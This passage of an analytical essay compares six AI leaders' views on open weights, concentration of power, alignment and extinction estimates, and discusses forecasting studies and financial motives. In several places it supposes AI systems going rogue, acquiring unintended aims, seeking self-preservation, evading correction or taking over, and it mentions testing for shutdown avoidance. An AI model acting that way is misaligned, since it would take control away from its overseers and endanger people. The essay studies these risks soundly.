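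Disclosure rules do little to concentrate AI, because a developer can publish a safety plan and report incidents whether or not it releases its model's weights. They also do little to stop someone from misusing a model that is already public. Three months later California passed SB 53, which follows much of the report and which Anthropic supported. The law also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If the state pays for enough chips, the cluster could help address Li's complaint that universities can't study AI independently.

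### Amodei: dangerous people and dangerous institutions

Although Amodei is the industry's best-known sceptic about powerful open models, he wrote in his January 2026 essay that people should probably worry "substantially more" about large, established actors using AI to seize power than about criminals and terrorists misusing it.

He argues that few individuals have both the wish and the skill to kill on a large scale. Someone able to make a plague virus probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the patience and training. A model that can guide a beginner through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would remove this protection. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

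Ng doubts that AI will let terrorists produce biological weapons. He told the Senate forum that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. He argued that making and spreading a biological weapon takes laboratory work that advice can't replace, and most of the biologists he had spoken to agreed. He also suggested that the arrival of many cheap new cures would be an early warning, because drug companies have more money and skill than terrorists and should be able to produce cures with AI before terrorists can produce weapons with it.

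The warning might come too late. Amodei notes in his June essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators, a delay terrorists wouldn't face. The number of promising drug candidates would give an earlier warning than the number of cures. Ng is right, though, that a model's knowledge matters less if the physical steps stay difficult, and society can make those steps harder. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Requiring these companies to screen orders would reduce the danger from both open and closed models.

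#### Chips before weights

When American officials considered banning Chinese open models in July 2026, Amodei opposed the ban. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or a foreign army from using them. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that China's government keeps secret.

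He wants three other measures. The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should stop people from smuggling them there. It should crack down on large-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The open letter's signatories say that access to strong models helps defenders. Amodei thinks this may be wrong for biology, where an attacker might need only weeks and a vaccine campaign takes years at best. He wants to use tests to determine whether an open model is too dangerous, rather than ban open models in advance. But a strict test, like a strict licence, could have the same effect as a ban.

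Export controls are meant to keep democracies in the lead, but they don't reduce concentration overall, because they leave a few American companies and the American government with even more of the strongest AI. Amodei responds that both the companies and the government need checks at home. He proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own people, because soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and an army of drones might not. He would also give anyone facing government action the right to advice from an AI as capable as the one the government is using.

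#### AI companies as a danger

Amodei includes his own industry in the warning. In the January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. They own the data centres, understand the technology best and reach many millions of users every day, so they could use their products to brainwash people. In June he compared them to the East India Company, which came to govern much of India. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

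Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold the company to its mission. Such bodies have a poor record under pressure. OpenAI's non-profit board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trust would be a weak check on employees and investors if it could act only with their agreement.

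Amodei doesn't think open weights solve the problem either. He argues on X that they shift power only a little, towards whoever has the most chips. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding one copy takes about eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A university could afford that, but only a very large company could run 100,000 copies. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it was short of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

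Open weights give many people a capable model without giving them equal power. They are still valuable, because a hospital that can run the best model from a few months ago on its own machines depends much less on a supplier than one that can't.

### Sutskever held both fears

Sutskever was worrying about openness within weeks of helping to found OpenAI. In January 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders about an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had argued that openness might be dangerous, because if AI suddenly became very powerful and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from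 AI, and thought the company didn't have to share the science. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its legal dispute with Musk, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes it.

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to them to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't fully understand why he wanted to be chief executive. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit in 2024.

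The two emails are consistent. Sutskever opposed letting either everyone or one person have the most powerful AI. That leaves control by a limited group whose members can stop each other. OpenAI tried this with a non-profit board. Sutskever has not said in any detail what would work better.

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size or training data, Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. He expected it to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He also said that competition was then a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected this to change. That admission supports Ng's argument that companies have commercial reasons to oppose open-source AI.

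More than three years later, not everyone agrees with Sutskever that publishing weights is dangerous. OpenAI itself has published weights since he left, and it signed the letter defending open weights. He may still be right about the danger, but he was wrong about how soon people would agree on it. In July 2026 he signed a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists him and Amodei among the 1,324 employees of AI companies who asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

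### Hassabis and Karpathy

Hassabis has given away more useful AI than most advocates of openness. DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in 2021 and later released predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps those of its Gemini models private. In a July 2025 podcast interview, Hassabis described the problem as keeping powerful systems from bad actors, including rogue states, while letting good actors build on them, and said he hadn't heard a clear solution.

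Hassabis seems less worried than Sutskever about who holds the power. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and he co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and companies should help support national security. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, later resigned from DeepMind over its deal with the Pentagon.

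The body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Amodei supports the idea. Such a body could hire experts and move faster than a ministry, but leading companies would have influence over the rules for their challengers, and Ng objects to this. Its value would depend heavily on who sat on the board.

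Karpathy leans towards openness. In an April 2025 essay, *Power to the people*, he observed that most powerful technologies reach governments and large companies first, while chatbots had helped ordinary people most. He wrote that Bill Gates couldn't buy a better version of ChatGPT than anyone else, though this might not last if money began to buy much better AI. On the No Priors podcast in March 2026, he said he distrusted centralisation and liked having open models a little behind the best closed ones, so that new capabilities appeared first under someone's control and then became available to everyone. He joined Anthropic two months later and hasn't publicly explained how the move fits with this view.

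His arrangement partly addresses both sides' concerns. The delay gives defenders time, and the later release limits how long a company can keep an ability to itself. The arrangement works only if the delay is long enough for defenders to prepare.

### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones in mid-2026 ranged from about three to six months. After Moonshot's release, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thought closed models had been about six months ahead for several years and would probably stay there. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and companies may have unreleased models that make the true gap larger.

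Alexander is less worried about open models taking over than he was in the essay Sutskever answered. He argues that if closed AI turns out to be safe and open AI doesn't, the closed systems will have six months to warn people and prepare defences. He worries more about misuse.

A gap of a few months matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggest, a model four months behind can finish tasks about 46 per cent as long as the leader's, and one six months behind about 32 per cent. Faster progress therefore makes closed companies more dominant at any given moment, but defenders still get only a few months to prepare for each new ability, and the abilities arrive in larger jumps.

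### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them.

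This supports Amodei's claim that criminals use open models, but it also shows that keeping weights private doesn't keep criminals out. The Batch describes a grey market in which resellers offer Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as 10 per cent of the normal price, sometimes through accounts opened with stolen credit cards. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. A company can close such accounts when it finds them, whereas it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. In this case, though, Anthropic found the accounts only after those exchanges had taken place.

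The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, goes further and argues that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with bad intentions could leak it, perhaps before anyone had finished testing it. The risk is real, but it is a reason for better security. A thief would probably keep the model or sell it to a few buyers, whereas publishing it would make it available to every criminal at once.

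No biological attack has so far been traced to an open model. That offers limited reassurance, because open models have only recently approached the ability that worries Amodei.

### Who controls the strongest models

The fear of concentration also became more concrete in 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the American government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out licensing. Ng, who had expected worse, called the order "a reasonable compromise" that week.

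*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to take the models offline altogether and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to disclose how the scheme worked, according to The Information.

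This is close to the worst version of a licence, because officials can withdraw a model without published standards and companies can't tell in advance what will satisfy them. It supports both Ng's distrust of regulators and Amodei's argument for a proper law, which would at least limit the grounds on which officials could act. The episode also shows an advantage of open weights, since no order could have taken a published model away from the people who had already downloaded it.

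Computing power is still very unequal between countries. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, so the American site could run roughly 14 times as many copies of the same model. Two sites are weak evidence about national totals, but the gap is consistent with the 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money.

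Kimi K3 came within a few months of the American frontier despite export controls. Either the controls affect the quality of a country's best model less than Amodei hopes, or distillation and smuggling are offsetting them, as he believes. The controls look more effective at limiting how many copies of a model China can run, and for a surveillance state or an army, that number may matter as much as a few months' lead.

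### Facts that would change their minds

The share of serious attacks that involve open models could overstate the danger of publishing them. Suppose investigators trace 100 attacks and find open models in 60 of them. If 50 of those attackers would otherwise have bought stolen access to a closed model, only 10 of the attacks depended on an open one. Police and security firms could estimate this number by tracking what criminals do after a closed developer shuts down their accounts. If most switch to an open model and carry on, Ng should worry more about open weights. If most buy new accounts, Amodei should worry less about open weights and more about the security of closed models.

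Waiting for real cases of misuse is too dangerous in biology. Researchers could instead ask people without laboratory training to grow and modify a harmless virus, giving half of them the best open model with its refusals removed and the other half only a search engine. Ng's comparison with the Olympics would fail if many people with the model succeeded and few with only the search engine did. If both groups failed at the laboratory work, Amodei would have less reason to restrict open models, at least until the next generation.

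Ng's charge about the ladder can also be checked once a country has a testing law. The regulator could publish how long each company waits, what it pays and how often it fails. If newcomers waited much longer than large companies with equally risky models, that would prove Ng's charge. If the law mostly delayed the leaders, as Amodei says his proposals would, Ng should drop the charge, at least against that law.

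Evidence about concentration will be harder to get, because a company or government that was abusing powerful AI would try to hide it. One useful sign would be how much outsiders can still do without the leading developers' permission. If universities and small companies can run models a few months behind the best, they can check many of those developers' claims and switch to other models. If the gap grew to two or three years, Amodei's checks on companies and governments would have to work almost perfectly, and he would have a much stronger reason to want open models than he does now.

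## The positions side by side, and whether the four questions explain them

The table gives each leader's most recent clear answer to each of the four questions, followed by their overall verdict. S marks a position the leader has stated, and I marks one inferred from related remarks or actions. An empty cell means the leader has not answered in public.

| Leader | Do current methods soon reach AGI? | Will agents have aims of their own? | Can alignment be solved along the way? | Is openness or concentration the greater danger? | Overall verdict |
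|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, in a year or two (S, mid-2026) | Some will, unless developers take care (S, Jan 2026) | Yes, with more time (S, Nov 2026) | Concentration, though he fears misuse too (S, Jan 2026) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (S, Sept 2025) |
| Hassabis | Even odds by the end of the decade, with one or two breakthroughs (S, Jan 2026) | Possibly (S, 2025) | Yes, with time and cooperation (S, Jan 2026) | Openness, slightly (I, July 2025) | Risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible (S, July 2025) |
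| Sutskever | No, new ideas needed; 5 to 20 years (S, Nov 2025) | Probably (I, Dec 2024) | Perhaps, if models generalize better (I, Nov 2025) | Both: against open-sourcing (S, March 2023) and one person's control (S, Sept 2017) | Extinction possible, no figure (S, July 2023) |
| Karpathy | No, dependable agents about ten years off (S, Oct 2025) | Some will go rogue (S, Oct 2025) | | Concentration (I, March 2026) | Gradual loss of control likely (S, Oct 2025) |
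| Ng | No, training takes too much manual work (S, late 2025) | Very unlikely (S, Dec 2023) | Yes, by ordinary engineering (S, Dec 2023) | Concentration (S, Dec 2023) | Extinction one in 10 million over a century (S, Dec 2023); "science fiction" (S, Sept 2026) |
| Li | Not from language alone (S, Nov 2025) | Probably not (I, 2024) | | Concentration (I, Aug 2024) | Respects the fear of extinction, finds present harms more urgent (S, Nov 2023) |

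Sutskever's and Li's verdicts are three years old, so either of them may have changed their mind since.

### Comparing the leaders in pairs

If one of the four questions explained the verdicts, leaders who answered it the same way would reach similar verdicts. Sutskever and Ng both think present methods fall short of general intelligence, yet Sutskever fears extinction and Ng calls it science fiction. Their different timelines can't explain this, because Ng's one-in-10-million estimate covers a hundred years, and even Sutskever's slowest forecast has superintelligence arriving in 2045, less than a quarter of the way through that period.

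Ng and Sutskever seem to disagree more about how powerful AI will eventually become. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion partly by this expectation. One group expects AI to take over much of the work people do but leave the basic structure of economies and states in place. Ng fits that group, but Sutskever doesn't. The distinction is useful, though the paper comes from the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, so its description of less worried experts calls for some caution.

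Amodei sells agents, Ng teaches people to build them, and both think engineers can make AI safe. They differ about whether the usual process of finding and fixing faults can keep up with the present pace of development, so recording a plain yes for both on the alignment question leaves out most of their disagreement.

The question about openness explains the positions less well. Amodei, Ng and Karpathy all worry about concentration of power but disagree widely about AI risk, and Sutskever worries about both dangers. Their answers help explain which laws they support, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

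Of the leaders' answers to the four questions, those on whether AI will have aims of its own match their verdicts most closely. The four leaders who expect this, or think it possible, all take loss of control seriously. Ng and Li, who don't expect it, worry more about other things. Karpathy and Ng both doubted that general intelligence was close, and both distrust centralised power, but Karpathy expects some AI systems to go rogue and Ng doesn't.

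This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the six answers are inferences and six people are very few. The question also overlaps with the verdict, since anyone who expects AI to turn against people will naturally be afraid of that. And if Ng changed his answer, his verdict might not change much.

### What the two best-known numbers require

Ng reached one in 10 million by multiplying three probabilities. He gave the lowest, less than 0.1 per cent, to a leading AI system going rogue and adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He gave less than 1 per cent each to the other leading systems failing to stop it and to it gaining the means to kill everyone. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable.

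If the incidents of 2026 persuaded Ng that the first step was as likely as not, his result would rise to one in 20,000. That is 500 times higher but still low enough for him to call extinction a remote possibility. So changing his mind about rogue agents would not, on its own, change his conclusion. None of the four questions covers the last step, killing everyone. Ng thinks this would be very hard even for a future AI, because the AI would probably have to make the Earth uninhabitable.

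To see how far apart he and Amodei are, suppose a catastrophe needs four conditions in turn: people build an AI that could overpower them, it acquires aims they didn't intend, nobody corrects it in time, and nobody can stop it afterwards. If p is the average chance of each condition once the earlier ones hold, then

$$p^4 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 1.8\%, \qquad p^4 = 0.25 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 71\%$$

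The averages here are geometric means, because the probabilities are multiplied together. Someone who gave every condition 1.8 per cent and then raised one to 71 per cent would still put the chance of catastrophe at only about one in 250,000. Someone who gave every condition 71 per cent and then lowered one to 1.8 per cent would go from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to about 0.6 per cent. One good argument can therefore nearly remove a worried person's fear, while a sceptic would have to be persuaded on several conditions to become worried.

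Because the conditions are not independent, multiplying separate estimates of them can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that AI will always be a controllable tool. If she is right, each of the four conditions has a 1 per cent chance. If she is wrong, each has a 90 per cent chance. Each condition's overall chance is then about 1.9 per cent, and multiplying the four together gives roughly one in 8 million. But the correct answer is about one in 150, because nearly all the danger comes from the 1 per cent chance that she is wrong about what AI is. To get down to one in 10 million, she would have to put the chance that she is wrong at about one in 7 million.

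Amodei's overall figure of 25 per cent is also easier to reach if the four conditions tend to hold or fail together. He could then give each condition much less than 71 per cent, though never less than 25.

The two published numbers also concern different harms and periods. Ng's is for extinction through an AI takeover within a century. Amodei gave his, without naming a period, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75 per cent. His two figures leave no room for any outcome in between, so he probably didn't mean either very precisely.

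### Two studies of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the views of worriers and sceptics closer together. It recruited 11 of each. The worriers were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at forecasting. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31.

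The worriers and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The worriers' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

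The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether testers at the group now called METR would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI, including the ability to avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worrier and a typical sceptic by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In one of its examples of a fairly informative question, a sceptic's estimate starts at 1 per cent, then rises to 3.4 per cent if the answer is alarming or falls to 0.4 per cent if it isn't.

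If Ng and Amodei are like these participants, experiments on agents and alignment could settle those questions without bringing the two men's verdicts much closer. But the participants were predicting how they would react to evidence they had not yet seen. A real incident may change people's minds more than they expect, and Amodei started calling for a slowdown after a real attack.

The two groups disagreed much more about the long run. They differed on how long AI would take to far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Three of these overlap with the questions about current methods, aims and alignment. The four questions leave out one step in Ng's calculation, the difficulty of killing everyone. Openness was not among the main disagreements.

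The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after people reached them. The worriers were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Ng starts close to the sceptics because he expects progress to depend on a lot of manual work. Sutskever emphasises how powerful future systems will be, which puts his starting point close to that of the worriers.

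#### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed more people in less depth. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Respondents rated their knowledge of eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said how far they agreed with nine statements.

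The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned. This supports the comparison of the six leaders, in which the question about aims fitted the verdicts best. It also gives reason to distrust calculations that treat the steps to catastrophe as independent, because people's answers about one step help predict their answers about the others.

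Only 27 per cent of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. But 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about half of the respondents agreed with this without agreeing that current methods are enough. Sutskever's combination of doubt about current methods and worry about risk is evidently common, though his position is much stronger than agreeing that researchers should be concerned.

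Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety worried less. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would seek the same means. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

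The evidence for that is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers, who know the terminology and worry about the risks as part of their job, could have produced much of this correlation alone. When Field gave respondents a short article to read, in most cases a warning about technology, their opinions hardly changed.

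People may also read about AI risk because they already worry about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he long avoided the subject because he feared acquiring moral responsibilities he didn't want. He writes that until recently his objections were the kind that people who have studied the matter answered long ago. Ng can't be dismissed as unfamiliar with the arguments. He told the senators that he had talked to many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still could not see a plausible path to it.

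### Different meanings of "risk"

Some people who give a p(doom) mean the probability of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Amadori and colleagues list Amodei's older range of 10 to 25 per cent among estimates of extinction through loss of control, though they note that it also covers deliberate misuse.

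People also confuse the periods these estimates cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this correctly but then describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. Shendruk's main objection is still sound, because no data lie behind such numbers and a percentage makes a guess sound like a measurement. The objection applies equally to very low estimates, such as one in 10 million.

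Asking a broader question can nearly close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its participants about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worriers' was 40. Both the harm and the period changed, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. But many of the sceptics clearly did not expect AI to go well forever.

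Differences in definition explain Li's position quite well, because she mostly has other harms in mind. But Ng's and Amodei's figures are much too far apart for definitions to explain the gap.

### Different burdens of proof

Ng told the senators that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen". He wrote that he can't prove it won't, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. On this view, people who warn of extinction have to show how it could plausibly happen before anyone acts on the warning. Ng also thinks the warnings do harm now, because they discourage students from entering the field and take up politicians' limited time.

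Gowers doesn't know how worried to be about AI, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the danger. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

By the same arithmetic, Ng's estimate implies an average of about 800 deaths over a century, which would justify very little. Gowers's argument therefore still depends on the probability. It works for someone who puts the risk at about one in a thousand, as the typical sceptic in the 2023 study did. Many of those sceptics found their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that a 1 per cent risk was high. Ng's figure is about ten thousand times lower than theirs, so he is an outlier even among sceptics, at least if he meant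 it literally.

Li and Ng's views on the burden of proof explain their disagreement better than any of the four questions does. The California working group that Li helped lead recommended disclosure and outside assessment despite its doubts about the most extreme warnings. Ng wants better evidence before governments restrict the technology, but he too asked the Senate forum for more transparency from large platforms, along with more money for agencies to study the risks.

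It also separates Amodei from his harshest critics. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström wants the company to stop now, without waiting for proof that nobody can.

### Money

People on both sides accuse their opponents of financial motives. Besides making his charge about large companies and the ladder, Ng told the senators in 2023 that non-profits invented phantoms to raise money and that individuals gained fame and speaking fees, though he allowed that some of the worriers were sincere. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia sells the chips behind much of the AI boom, so Huang has an equally good financial reason to dismiss the warnings.

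Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the one in the lead. Quartz reads Amodei's January essay partly as an effort to position his company, though the essay calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". His financial interest is most likely to distort his belief that careful companies can build AI safely, because he says he would have to stop building it if he gave up that belief.

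Sutskever's investors, who now include Nvidia, are paying for a route to superintelligence that larger companies don't have. If the old methods were enough when scaled up, his company would have little to offer investors, so he has a financial reason to say they aren't. Fear of superintelligence also helps to sell a company with "safe" in its name. But Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030, so investors evidently don't have to share Sutskever's fears to back him.

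Ng's AI Fund makes money when its start-ups do well, and start-ups benefit from cheap open models and light rules on the underlying technology. His online school needs students, and he complained to the senators that fear of extinction was putting students off. Amazon appointed him to its board in 2024, shortly after it finished investing $4 billion in Anthropic, so he gained a connection to Amodei's company as well. The rules he favours for particular applications would apply to some businesses of the kind he finances, although he wants lighter rules for small ones.

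The other three have interests too. Hassabis works for Google, Karpathy works for Anthropic, and Li's company does better if investors believe language models are not enough.

These interests fit many of the leaders' particular claims, but they don't explain well why the leaders reached opposite verdicts. Ng made his joke about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, before he founded AI Fund or his school. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever was worrying about unscrupulous people building unsafe AI in January 2016, eight years before Safe Superintelligence existed. All three already worked in the industry, but it seems more likely that their views shaped the companies they started than that the companies shaped their views. Money may still make it harder for them to change their minds.

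People with much less at stake disagree just as widely. The superforecasters in the 2023 study had no AI company to protect, and the worriers' final estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Some of the worriers may have depended on funding for safety work, the motive Ng attributes to non-profits, but that can't explain why the superforecasters hardly changed their estimates.

There is good reason not to take someone's word for a claim they profit from, but the claim can sometimes be checked. Nobody needs to trust Amodei to read METR's account of the July attack, and anyone can dispute Ng's three probabilities without knowing what AI Fund owns. A financial interest matters most where outsiders can't check for themselves. When Anthropic removes evidence from METR's published assessments, for example, most people have to rely on the company and the few evaluators who saw that evidence.
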